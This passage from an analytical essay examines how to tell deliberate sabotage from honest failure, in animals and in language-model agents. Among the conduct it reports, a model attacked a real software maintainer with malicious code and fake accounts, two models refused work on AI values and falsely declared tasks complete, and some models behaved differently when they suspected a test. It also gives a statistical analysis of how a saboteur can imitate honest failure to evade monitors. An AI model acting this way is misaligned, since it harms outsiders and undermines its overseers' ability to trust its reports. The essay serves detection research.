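The macaques clearly distinguished the situations, but they may not have been judging the experimenter's willingness. A macaque is more likely to grab for a raisin behind an open hole than behind a closed one. Grabbing also leaves less time to beg, which could explain why the macaques begged least from the unwilling person, the opposite of what the chimpanzees did. Threats are harder to explain this way, but they took up only about a seventh of a second per unwilling trial. Canteloup and Meunier conclude that macaques understand goal-directed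 actions in the modest sense that they use a person's movements, the immediate intentions those movements show, and physical obstacles to predict whether they are likely to get food.

Some of the results also look less certain than reported. Canteloup and Meunier report a highly significant difference between 46.8% and 45.5% of time spent looking elsewhere, though each figure has a standard error of at least two percentage points. The analysis may have treated moments from the same trial as independent evidence. The difference in grabbing is large enough to be credible even if it did.

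Other experiments leave the question open. Capuchin monkeys distinguished a person who was unwilling to give them food from one who was unable to, but not when inanimate rods made the same movements, so they were not just reacting to how the food moved. But in another test, neither capuchins nor Tonkean macaques showed that they could tell a deliberate signal from an accidental one. In an early experiment that Tomasello describes, chimpanzees did not prefer a person who spilled their juice by accident over one who deliberately poured it on the floor.

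A further problem with detecting saboteurs this way is that people can fake an honest failure. The "unable" people in these experiments were acting. The person who dropped the chimpanzee's food had planned to drop it, and the chimpanzee was patient anyway. The experiments therefore tested whether animals respond to the appearance of an honest failure.

### Apparent sabotage in a simulated laboratory

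The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, has tested language models for sabotage by making controlled changes to their situation. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) covers four models from 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5 and three versions of Anthropic's Claude. Each model worked as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, while another model played the user and invented the results of the assistant's commands. The tasks gave the assistant chances to do poor work on purpose. Some involved helping to make a model less inclined to preserve itself.

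A language model graded the transcripts and flagged a small proportion as sabotage. Human reviewers read some of the flagged transcripts and found that every one had been wrongly flagged. In most, the assistant had done something less than ideal and given a reasonable justification. Souly and colleagues could not completely rule out sabotage, since a skilled saboteur would also give reasonable justifications, but their best guess is that the models occasionally misunderstood the scenario.

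The models did often refuse to help, and the design made it possible to test whether they were protecting themselves. In some scenarios the assistant was working on its own replacement, and in others on a different model. If the assistants were protecting themselves, they should have refused less often when working on a different model, but the change made no overall difference. This test is imperfect, because an assistant might expect even a different model to replace it. The purpose of the research did affect two of the Claude models, which refused far more often when the work concerned a model's values or self-preservation than when it concerned something like mathematics.

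When these two models objected to a task and had no user to discuss it with, they often declared it complete without having attempted it. An observer reading the logs might mistake this kind of refusal for shirking or sabotage. After two or three automatic reminders to continue, the models sometimes reconsidered whether the task was harmful and did the work.

### Replaying an incident with the facts corrected

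In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Instead, it submitted malicious code to a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, and says that AISI had allowed internet access and that the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the attempt caused no real-world harm.

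Mythos 5 was trying to complete its task to a stranger's detriment, not to sabotage its own side, so it was more like the selfish scout than the saboteur. An innocent explanation also needed testing. The model had called the people it targeted "personas", so it may have thought they were characters in the exercise. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI's researchers did not yet know in August how far the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

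If a scout smashes a neighbor's window because it takes the house for a stage set, telling it that the house is real should stop it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran a version of this test:

1. When an agent's history grows too long, the agent continues from a summary of its work. The researchers took Mythos 5's summary from just before it submitted the malicious code.
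2. They removed wording that described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications. Some of these said that the maintainer was a real outsider, that the maintainer was not an authorized target, or that the attack would affect real people.
3. They let the model continue from the edited summary, with another program inventing the results of its commands so that nothing reached the internet. They did this 25 times for each of nine numbers of clarifications.
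4. Separately, they gave the model the same summaries and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the task allowed it.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with all 16, it still continued the attack in each of 25 runs (Järviniemi and colleagues count preparing an attack as continuing it). When they then added a section explicitly telling the model not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

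The questions in the fourth step checked that the repair had worked. The model could state the facts correctly, so missing information does not explain why it carried on. The facts alone did not stop it in any run, but the ban stopped it in 22 of 25. An agent that wanted to hurt the maintainer would have had little reason to obey the ban. The results fit an agent that puts finishing its task first and gives too little weight to strangers' interests unless somebody forbids the act.

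Like the careless scout, a model that can state a fact may still fail to think of it while working. In the replays, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model, included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people.

Mythos 5's mistakes about the maintainer also favored one conclusion, that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 favored that conclusion. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers keep such a file, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. As its attack went on, Mythos 5 said increasingly often that the maintainer was simulated. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen during 25 of these runs and judged that in 18 of them the new evidence suggested the maintainer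 was real.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its tasks, though they say their evidence for this cause is indirect. If they are right, the model's goal was shaping its beliefs, so a sincere false belief excuses it less than it excused the scout, whose belief came from a sensor wired in reverse. Correcting one such belief may only lead the agent to find another justification.

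Like Mythos 5, five of the six other models in the main comparison, from Anthropic and OpenAI, often continued the attack under conditions in which they said it would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The result depended partly on the question the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, still showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their conduct.

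In a broader experiment with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that models held back by obstacles would attack more often without them, so making the attack easier would be a good way to tell these models from ones that object to the attack itself.

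### Questioning the suspect

Questions are cheaper than replays, and a team can ask them while it works. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, built a system called AgentXposed that questions language-model agents. It borrows from the Reid technique, a method of criminal interrogation, and from a personality model with six traits, one of which combines honesty with humility. A language model rates each agent from 1 to 10 on every trait, using its role description and early messages, and updates the ratings as the team works. If $s_{k,0}$ is the first rating on trait $k$ and $s_{k,t}$ is the rating after turn $t$, questioning begins when

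$$\frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} |s_{k,t} - s_{k,0}| > 1.$$

The system bases each new question on the agent's earlier answers and looks for contradictions without accusing the agent directly. The size of the shift in the ratings determines the verdict.

Xie and colleagues tested this on teams answering multiple-choice questions. Each team had one agent secretly instructed to disrupt the work. The ranges cover three ways of organizing the team.

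| What the malicious agent did | Malicious agents caught | Accused agents that were malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Argued for a plausible but worse answer | 74–78% | 81–84% |
| Changed the question | 66–70% | 77–79% |
| Presented invented facts as common knowledge | 66–68% | 77–79% |
| Wasted time with needless checks | 56–64% | 75–78% |

Between 16% and 25% of the accused agents were therefore loyal, even though every team included a malicious agent. The best result in the table is consistent with the system catching 62 of 80 malicious agents and accusing 12 loyal ones. If each team had three members, the system accused 7.5% of loyal agents. At the same rates, about nine in ten accusations would be false if only one agent in 100 were malicious.

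The loyal agents in this test also ran on the same model as the malicious ones, and none was faulty, unusually unskilled or following a different convention. The test shows that AgentXposed can often pick out an agent with secret instructions from ordinary colleagues, but not that it can tell such an agent from an honest one that is failing. A loyal agent that checks everything three times might look much like the time-waster. Measuring changes in personality could also miss an agent that was hostile from its first message, since its personality may not change.

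In another of Xie and colleagues' experiments, when the system flagged an agent, a simulated client reminded it of its role and the team's goal. The teams' accuracy improved, even though the disruptive agents had instructions to promote worse answers. A partner who explained the code to a suspect and saw it improve might conclude that the suspect had honestly misunderstood, but in these teams that conclusion would often have been wrong.

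Innocent people sometimes confess under the pressure of interrogation. Language models may be at least as vulnerable, because they tend to go along with what a questioner suggests. AgentXposed does not depend on confessions, but it measures change, and pressure can also change an honest agent's tone. If 30% of saboteurs and 3% of loyal agents confess under questioning, a confession has a likelihood ratio of 10. With a 1% base rate of sabotage, about 91% of those who confess are then innocent. It is safer to ask for something that an innocent agent could not know. For example, a saboteur that admits to lying can list the doors that really held the supplies last week, but a scout with a reversed sensor cannot.

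Reassuring answers are no more reliable than confessions. Once its summary contained enough clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said that the attack would harm a real person. An interviewer might have let it continue after hearing this, and it would have gone on with the attack. Answers are more useful for finding out what an agent knows than for predicting what it will do. If a scout points to the correct door when an engineer asks, but still names the other one to its partner, the engineer can rule out a broken sensor.

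### When the suspect recognizes the test

A model that suspects it is being tested may change its behavior. If it believes its surroundings are simulated, it may do things it would not do to real people, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. It may also behave better than usual if it believes somebody is checking its loyalty, which would make it look less dangerous than it is.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran into both problems. In 89% of the broader experiment's runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the results of its commands were fabricated, so they left it out of their main analysis of the replays. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's newer models considered this much more often and attacked much less. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts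 to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the drop in attacks comes from better training or from recognizing the test. AISI's researchers say that they cannot confidently credit training.

They also argue that evaluators should not dismiss bad conduct just because a model says it is in a simulation. The model can be wrong, as Mythos 5 was when it said this about a real person. OpenAI found signs that its models suspected a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic, which was real work. An attack on an outsider also breaks the model's instructions whether or not the outsider exists.

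A more realistic setting helps only up to a point. Souly and colleagues built an imitation of a coding assistant's environment and asked models to tell its transcripts from records of real use. On ordinary tasks, the best model was right 62% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The models did much better on tasks that offered a chance of sabotage, often because they noticed how sensitive and high-stakes the situations were.

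A scout whose sensor has never been checked may likewise guess why an engineer has arrived with a new one. A team can make such visits less revealing by replacing sensors and restating the code for every scout at random times. The team would also learn from these routine checks how often trusted scouts fail to improve after a repair, which it would otherwise have to guess.

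## What detectors in teams of language-model agents have shown

Teams of language-model agents usually leave a written record of their messages to one another, so another language model can read it and look for a saboteur. Several research groups tested such detectors in 2026, and one reported a success rate of 98%. How much such a figure means depends on which honest agents the test included.

Suppose a researcher tests a detector on 100 scouts that lie and 100 honest scouts that name the correct door. A detector that flags every scout that names the wrong door classifies all 200 correctly, although it has no information about intent. If the honest scouts have reversed sensors and so name the wrong door, the same detector flags all 100 of them. The first test shows only that the detector detects failure, so the researcher has to include honest agents that fail to find out whether it can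 tell malice from honest failure.

A sound benchmark would therefore have these features:

- Honest agents fail as often as the saboteurs do, on the same tasks and with similar errors.
- The honest failures come from faults, weak skill and unfamiliar conventions, with a separate false-accusation rate for each.
- Some teams contain no saboteur, and the detector may answer "nobody".
- The researchers decide in advance which agents are saboteurs, so the correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the transcript.
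- A crude rule, such as accusing whoever made the most errors, runs on the same data for comparison.

### An auditor that always accuses someone

Laws and colleagues, whose theorem treats contradictory signed messages as proof of malice, also built an auditor to detect attacks that obey the signing protocol. They tested it on teams of four agents that pass a task along a chain. Each agent holds only some of the facts needed for the answer. For every step, the auditor receives the task the agent was given, the part it chose to do, its result and the work it passed on. It also receives the number of steps so far and the total time. A language model, gpt-6.1-sol, then names the malicious agent and gives a reason.

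The researchers tried 13 attacks, each with one malicious agent, on 20 tasks repeated five times. On average, the malicious agent was among those accused 98% of the time. Four attacks break the signing protocol, so signature checks catch them without the language model. However, these checks implicate a loyal agent along with the attacker. On the other nine attacks, the model named one agent and was correct about 97% of the time.

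For seven attacks, Laws and colleagues also tried a prompt asking which agent's mistake caused a wrong answer. The table shows how often each prompt led to the right agent.

| What the malicious agent did | Prompt about a mistake | Prompt about an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Returned a wrong answer to the user | 94% | 100% |
| Told another agent to return a wrong answer | 92% | 99% |
| Passed on a wrong intermediate result | 49% | 83% |
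| Passed the task to the least capable agent | 30% | 92% |
| Kept sending the task out and asking for it back | 94% | 100% |
| Asked one agent for its stored memories | 14% | 100% |
| Asked every agent for its stored memories | 78% | 100% |

The auditor did worst on the wrong intermediate result, the attack that most resembles an honest mistake. It did best on acts with few innocent explanations, such as asking colleagues for private memories unrelated to the task.

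The second prompt states that exactly one agent is an adversary and instructs the model to pick one even if no agent is obviously malicious. On a transcript from an honest team, an auditor that followed these instructions would accuse an innocent agent every time. Laws and colleagues ran this auditor only on transcripts of attacks, so they did not measure its false-accusation rate on honest teams.

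The auditor is meant for cases where a user already suspects a problem, such as after a wrong answer. But honest teams also gave wrong answers, in 9 of 100 runs with gpt-6.1-sol and 62 of 100 with the weaker Qwen3.8-27B. Suppose an attacker spoils one task in 100 and the user sends every wrong answer to the auditor. Even if the auditor identified every attacker, about 90% of its accusations would be false with gpt-6.1-sol and 98% with Qwen3.8-27B.

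In 2024, Huang and colleagues had already used prompts that presupposed bad intent, asking a model to spot "deliberate errors". They called the agents faulty in the title of their study, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, but Laws and colleagues cite it as an example of an attack through intentional mistakes. Including the word "deliberate" in a prompt gives the model no further evidence about which errors were deliberate.

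### Finding who erred

The prompt about a mistake comes from research on failure attribution, which is the task of identifying the agent and the step responsible for a team's failure. The best-known benchmark, Who&When, consists of failed runs whose errors arose naturally. The correct answer for each run is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

In October 2026, *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang) compared eight methods on Who&When and its successor, Who&When Pro. The paper's own method, also called BLADE, found the right step at least as often as any other on every set of runs.

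| Failed runs | BLADE names the right agent | BLADE names the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-crafted teams | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Who&When, algorithm-generated teams | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Who&When Pro, Magentic-One teams | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| Who&When Pro, DyLAN teams | 59.2% | 56.6% |
| Who&When Pro, MetaGPT teams | 65.4% | 65.4% |

On the hand-crafted teams, another method named the right agent slightly more often, 63.8% of the time. Other models and methods do no better at finding the decisive step. In *ReCast* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna judged runs one step at a time and found the decisive step in 16–32% of them, depending on the set of runs.

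BLADE works in three stages:

1. It estimates which earlier steps each step relied on.
2. It examines the most important of these handoffs and judges whether the receiving agent used the information faithfully, introduced an error, passed on an existing one or repaired it.
3. It reads the whole run together with these findings and picks the decisive step, which need not be one that the second stage flagged.

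In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a program correctly identifies Braintree and Honolulu as the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ends up in the final answer. BLADE's second stage is designed to attribute the error to the agent that misread the result, rather than to the agents that repeated it. This would protect an honest agent that relays a saboteur's lie. But none of the labels concerns intent, so an agent that wrote "Quincy" on purpose would get the same label as one that misread the result. A team can use failure attribution to decide which agent to investigate, but it needs other evidence to determine why that agent erred.

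Laws and colleagues' test includes saboteurs but no honest teams that fail. Who&When contains such failures, though it has no designated saboteurs. Researchers could run a sabotage detector on both sets, provided it had the option of accusing nobody.

Combining data from different sources can leave marks that reveal which part was added. *Who&When Pro* has 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run exactly up to some step and then inserting an error, so the error's location is certain. Guo and colleagues found that the Magentic-One runs included a log of the instructions given to each agent. In 636 of 811 runs, the inserted error was the only event that did not match its log entry. They removed the log before testing any method.

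*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examines a similar problem in AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes inserted errors with natural ones. A simple classifier that sees only one turn at a time tied with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It did better than GPT-4.1 on the inserted errors and worse on the natural ones, so which method appears better depends on the mix of errors. On another benchmark, Aegis, labeling every agent as faulty tied with GPT-4.1 on a common measure of accuracy, but was 19 percentage points behind at naming exactly the right set of agents.

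Saboteurs in experiments usually act on instructions inserted by researchers, while honest failures tend to arise naturally. A detector might therefore appear to recognize malice when it has only learned to recognize how those instructions affect an agent's style. Researchers can reduce this risk by also causing the honest failures with inserted material, for instance by giving an honest agent a false document.

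### An assistant that is honestly wrong a quarter of the time

One experiment does include honest errors. Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, had 25 teams of three students play 25 rounds of trivia with an AI assistant. In each round, the students divided influence points among themselves and the AI, and the team scored the points it had assigned to whoever was right. The AI was honest and 75% accurate for the first 10 rounds. For the other 15, it tried to lower the team's score, and it decided when to lie using a model of how the students' trust would change. When it lied, it agreed with the student who had been most accurate so far, if that student was wrong.

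Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026), in *Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs*, gave records of these games to language models and asked whether the AI was malicious. The prompt defined a malicious AI as one that intentionally gives wrong answers to sabotage the team, and a normal AI as one that tries to help but is sometimes wrong. This is the right question, and the records contain honest errors that can test whether the models distinguish them from sabotage.

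When the models saw ten rounds at a time, OpenAI's o3 was right 82% of the time, GPT-4.1 81% and GPT-4o 51%. Guessing would score 50%. With five rounds, o3 still scored 82%. GPT-4.1-mini labelled every five-round sample honest until Musaffar and colleagues trained it on 50 examples. It then scored about 83%. They report only overall accuracy for these tests, without a separate false-accusation rate.

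After training on 50 rounds, GPT-4.1-mini judged single rounds and caught every attack, but wrongly flagged 17.8% of the other rounds. It may have done this by flagging every wrong answer. The malicious AI attacked in 260 of its 375 rounds, which leaves 115 rounds without an attack, plus the 250 honest ones. At 75% accuracy, the honest AI would have been wrong in about 62 of these 365 rounds, or 17%. Flagging every wrong answer would therefore catch every attack, with almost the same false-alarm rate as the trained model.

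The published prompt lists the correct answer among the data, although the paper states that the detector cannot see it. If the detector did have the correct answer, it may have learned only to flag wrong answers.

The ten-round results have a similar weakness, because the malicious AI was wrong in 69% of rounds and the honest AI in 25%. An observer who knew the correct answers could call the AI malicious if it was wrong in at least five of the ten rounds. If rounds were independent, this rule would be right about 93% of the time, more often than o3 was. A fairer test would use an honest AI that was also wrong in 69% of rounds.

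The honest rounds also always came first. As a game went on, the students got to know one another and adjusted their trust, so a detector could pick up signs of a late round instead of malice. Starting half the teams with the malicious AI would remove this clue.

Musaffar and colleagues suggest waiting for several flagged rounds before accusing the AI. Three flagged rounds worked best in their data, with an accuracy of about 78%. But false alarms accumulate in longer games. If each honest round independently had a 17.8% chance of a false flag, an honest AI would reach three flags in 26% of ten-round games and 85% of 25-round games.

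Even a much lower false-alarm rate can produce many false accusations when saboteurs are rare. *StepShield* (2026), which tests monitors on single agents rather than teams, reports that its best monitor caught 95.4% of rogue behavior and had a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. Rogue behavior made up 8.1% of the test set, so about 60% of the monitor's alerts were correct. That share would be lower if failing honest agents set off the monitor more often than other honest agents.

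### Choosing answers by agreement

A team can also try to ignore bad answers without working out which agents are malicious. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) presented SecMAS, a method for teams in which a manager splits a task into parts and gives each part to several agents with the same role. The agents answer independently, and SecMAS converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. It then measures how similar the answers are and selects the one most similar to a large enough group of the others.

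When a detector scores each answer by its average similarity to the closest other answers, the number of answers it compares matters because attackers can collude. For example, if three honest agents give answers with a similarity of 0.9 to one another, two attackers might give nearly identical wrong answers, with a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.2 to the honest ones. Using the two closest answers, the honest answers score 0.9 and the wrong ones 0.575. Using only the single closest answer, the wrong answers score higher, at 0.95 against 0.9.

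Wang, Chen and Gong tested SecMAS with an attack they built, which drafts false answers, tries them on a simulated manager and revises them according to the result. The attack succeeded up to 100% of the time against existing ways of combining answers. They report that SecMAS withstood every attack they tried, including versions designed to beat it.

The method depends on most agents being honest and on the honest agents giving similar answers. The honest agents also have to be good at the task for the results to be useful. Suppose a team of three honest scouts and two saboteurs chooses between two doors by majority vote, and the saboteurs always vote for the wrong door. The team then chooses correctly only if all three honest scouts vote for the correct door. If each honest scout is independently right 95% of the time, the team is right in 86% of episodes, but if each is right 60% of the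 time, the team is right in only 22%. Honest scouts that learned from the same faulty handbook would outvote a scout that was right.

SecMAS does not label any agent as malicious, so it has no false-accusation rate. An answer can lose because it is malicious, mistaken or unusual, so a losing answer is poor evidence against the agent that gave it.

Other researchers blur the difference between malice and weak skill in the design of their experiments. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied networks of seven agents, up to six of them "malicious". For each task, they chose ten questions that a stronger model usually answers correctly and a weaker one often gets wrong, and they paired models such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo. The weaker model apparently played the malicious agents.

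One method gives more weight to confident agents. In one version, each agent states its confidence, and in another, a program estimates it from the model's internal activity. When the second version was used with seven agents, all connected to one another, only one had the right answer at first, but all seven ended up with it. This is a good result for a team with weak members, but a saboteur could state whatever confidence it liked. A saboteur that knew the right answer but gave a wrong one might also have quite different internal activity from a model that was merely confused.

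### Honest teams that look sabotaged

Most of these tests leave out honest failures, which are easy to produce. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) set up debates among three agents that all followed the same rules and were not told to deceive. Some agents first read a false passage that supported a wrong answer. The questions covered general knowledge, common sense and moral judgment, and the agents ran on three open-weight models.

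When one agent had read the passage, it argued for the intended wrong answer at the start of 30–64% of debates, depending on the model and the task. It disagreed with a given teammate in 50–93% of cases, compared with 7–39% for an agent that had not read the passage. A detector that looked for the member who kept opposing the others with a wrong answer would often pick this agent, even though it was misled by the passage and not malicious.

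The misinformed agent was no more persuasive than any other dissenter. Its answer spread because the agent disagreed more often and because of the speaking order. Teammates who disagreed with it adopted its answer 24–62% of the time when it spoke last, but at most 17% of the time when it spoke first. Because a wrong answer's success depends partly on speaking order, an observer might easily mistake it for skillful manipulation.

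Becker and colleagues also tried two remedies. A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points when all three agents had read the false passage and the team decided by vote. Adding an agent that listed unsupported claims before the vote changed 2–25% of final answers but never improved accuracy. They did not test a malice detector, so nobody knows how often one would mistake these misinformed agents for malicious ones.

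*When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) finds that honest agents may keep repeating false evidence after the deceiver who introduced it has left the team. A transcript that begins after the deceiver left would contain only honest agents, some of them repeating the false evidence, so an auditor forced to name a malicious agent would have to accuse an honest one.

Honest agents can waste time as well as spread errors. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked agents to schedule meetings for a professor and students. In one arrangement, two agents running on GPT-5.4 exchanged an average of 162 messages to book a single meeting, because they kept thanking and acknowledging each other. Laws and colleagues' auditor might well misclassify such a conversation as an attack meant to inflate costs.

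Chugh and colleagues then replaced one honest agent in a group scheduling a meeting with one that made excuses to stall the booking. With five teaching assistants in a group chat, teams running on GPT-5.4 booked the meeting in 60% of runs when everyone was honest and 10% when one agent was stalling. Failure was therefore only 2.25 times as likely with a staller, and each percentage comes from ten runs. They conclude that an agent often cannot tell strategic deception from honest communication, for example when nobody can check a claim until afterwards.

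Some researchers use "faulty" for agents that are incompetent, unavailable, misconfigured, compromised or malicious. Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025), in *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, use "rogue" for agents that may act despite being uncertain, such as one that ends a game with a guess. Their monitor intervenes when an error seems likely, and it improved performance by up to 20%. These labels suit researchers who want to prevent damage, but a detector that finds "faulty" or "rogue" agents has not necessarily found a saboteur.

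### Building the missing comparison

The table shows which agents each of the main studies compared.

| Study | Harmful agents | Honest agents | False-accusation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and colleagues | Attackers | Teammates of an attacker | Missing for honest teams |
| Guo and colleagues | None designated | Agents that made natural or inserted errors | Not applicable, since the method does not judge intent |
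| Musaffar and colleagues | An AI wrong in 69% of rounds | The same AI, wrong in 25% of rounds | 17.8% of rounds without an attack |
| Wang, Chen and Gong | Attackers, possibly colluding | A majority that mostly agrees | Not applicable, since the method accuses nobody |
| Becker and colleagues | None | Agents that had read false information | Missing, since they tested no detector |

Researchers could fill the gap with existing materials. In one set of debates, an honest agent would read one of Becker and colleagues' false passages, which supports answer B. In a matching set, the agent would read a true passage but have secret instructions to argue for B. A third set would use a weaker model that tends to choose B on its own, and a fourth would have no misinformed, weak or malicious member. The detector's task would be to identify the saboteur, if there was one.

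It should do this once with only the messages and once with everything each agent had read. A false passage in an agent's files would help explain its error, but the messages alone might be the same in both cases. If they were, no detector could do better than chance with the messages alone, and 50% on evenly mixed pairs would be the correct score.

The test would also need enough honest failures. To be 95% confident that a detector falsely accuses fewer than 1% of honest agents that fail, researchers would have to see about 300 independent failures with no false accusations. Laws and colleagues have 71 wrong answers from honest teams. If they let their auditor accuse nobody and it cleared every agent in all 71 runs, they could conclude only that it makes a false accusation in fewer than about 4% of such runs.

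## Saboteurs who imitate honest failure

A saboteur can hide by copying honest failures. One that lies in a random 40% of episodes has the same record as the scout that misreads clues, but it does no more damage than that scout would. To do more damage, it has to behave differently from the scout, and a detector can look for that difference.

### How imitation limits both sides

Choose an honest type that the team tolerates, such as the scout that misreads clues. Let $Q$ give the probability of each possible record when this scout is on the team, and let $P$ do the same for the saboteur. A record is everything the detector sees. The total variation distance between the two, as Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026) define it in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, is

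$$\delta = \sup_B |P(B) - Q(B)|,$$

where $B$ can be any set of records. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the saboteur and the honest scout give to the same event.

A detector accuses the teammate if the record falls in some set $B$. Its false-accusation rate for this honest type is $\alpha = Q(B)$, and it catches the saboteur with probability $P(B)$. These differ by at most $\delta$, so

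$$P(B) \le \alpha + \delta.$$

The same limit applies to a detector that sometimes decides by coin flip, because it only averages over several such sets. Statisticians usually express this limit by saying that a test's two error rates must add up to at least $1 - \delta$. *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) calls this the standard characterization of a test between two hypotheses. A cleverer detector can't get around the limit, though one with a fuller record might face a larger $\delta$.

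The damage bound follows from the same definition. Suppose the team return $R$ lies between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ and depends only on what the record contains. The average return is $R_{\min}$ plus the probability that $R$ exceeds $t$, added up over every $t$ in the range. For each $t$, "the return exceeds $t$" is an event like any other, so its probability changes by at most $\delta$ when the saboteur replaces the honest scout. Therefore

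$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R] - \mathbb{E}_P[R] = \int_{R_{\min}}^{R_{\max}} \big[Q(R>t) - P(R>t)\big]\,dt \;\le\; \delta\,(R_{\max} - R_{\min}).$$

### A team that scores from 0 to 100

Suppose returns run from 0 to 100, $\delta$ is 0.1 and the team accepts a false-accusation rate of 5%. Any detector then catches the saboteur at most 15% of the time. Compared with the honest scout, the saboteur lowers the team's average return by at most 10 points, for example from 60 to 50.

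The door game fits these numbers if the supplies are worth 100 points. A weak scout is right 60% of the time and a saboteur that flips a coin is right 50% of the time, so $\delta$ is 0.1 and the saboteur does the full 10 points of extra damage. But the best test catches only 6.25% of the saboteurs, not 15%, because to keep false accusations at 5% it can accuse only one in eight of the scouts that name the wrong door. Accusing every scout that names the wrong door would catch 50% of the saboteurs, but also accuse 40% of the weak scouts.

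A detector can do better if the saboteur's extra harm looks different from honest failure. Suppose the saboteur copies the weak scout in 90% of episodes and locks the correct door in the other 10%, which no loyal scout would do. If the team accuses everyone who locks the door and a random 5% of the others, it catches 14.5% of the saboteurs, which is close to the limit.

### Harm that the damage bound misses

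The damage bound depends on the range of the return, so it allows large expected damage when one act can be ruinous. Suppose a saboteur behaves like an honest scout except for a 1-in-10,000 chance of burning down a building worth a million points. Here $\delta$ is 0.0001, and a detector with a 5% false-accusation rate catches the saboteur at most 5.01% of the time. The saboteur's expected damage is about 100 points, which equals the entire ordinary range of the return.

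The return may also leave out some of the harm. A scout that copies the team's maps for a rival can still earn a perfect return. And if the return depends on something the detector can't see, the damage bound doesn't apply. A partner that never learns where the supplies were hears "left" about half the time from both honest scouts and saboteurs, so $\delta$ computed from the words alone is zero, even if the saboteur loses every episode.

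The bound also covers only the damage a saboteur does beyond that of the honest type it copies. The saboteur can choose which type to copy, and it does best to copy the worst one that the team keeps. If the team keeps scouts that are no better than a coin flip, a saboteur can flip a coin too with no risk of exposure, and the team loses 50 points per episode compared with having a perfect scout.

### How repeated play exposes a saboteur

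Small differences add up over many episodes. The table compares the saboteur that flips a coin with the scout that is right 60% of the time. The false-accusation rate is always 5%, and each episode is worth 100 points.

| Episodes | $\delta$ for the whole record | Limit $\alpha + \delta$ | Caught by the best test | Expected extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 15% | 6% | 10 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 31% | 16% | 100 |
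| 100 | 0.69 | 74% | 64% | 1,000 |
| 400 | 0.96 | 100% | 99% | 4,000 |

If the two kinds of scout are equally common, the best guess about which kind the team has is right with probability $(1+\delta)/2$, as Avital and colleagues note. This probability is 55% after one episode and 84% after 100.

How fast $\delta$ grows over many rounds depends on how the saboteur's behaviour differs from an honest agent's. Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, proves that if each of $n$ independent rounds has a distance of $d$, the distance for the whole record is at most $nd$ and at least about $0.18\sqrt{n}\,d$, until this lower bound reaches 0.18. He gives examples near both bounds. Suppose a saboteur has a 1% chance per round of doing something that honest agents never do. After 100 rounds, $\delta$ is 0.63. Now suppose a saboteur is right 49.5% of the time and an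 honest agent is right 50.5% of the time. The distance per round is again 0.01, but $\delta$ is at most 0.1 after 100 rounds and takes about 10,000 rounds to reach 0.68.

A saboteur that wants to stay hidden for longer therefore has to do less harm per episode. One that copies the weak scout can keep $\delta$ at 0.1 over 100 episodes only if it limits itself to about 1.2 extra wrong doors in total. Over 10,000 episodes, the limit is about 12.

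The saboteur could also copy the weak scout in 99 of 100 episodes and do extra harm only in the most important one. The weak scout would be wrong in that episode 40% of the time anyway, so a test with a 5% false-accusation rate catches this saboteur only 12.5% of the time.

### The rules of Avalon

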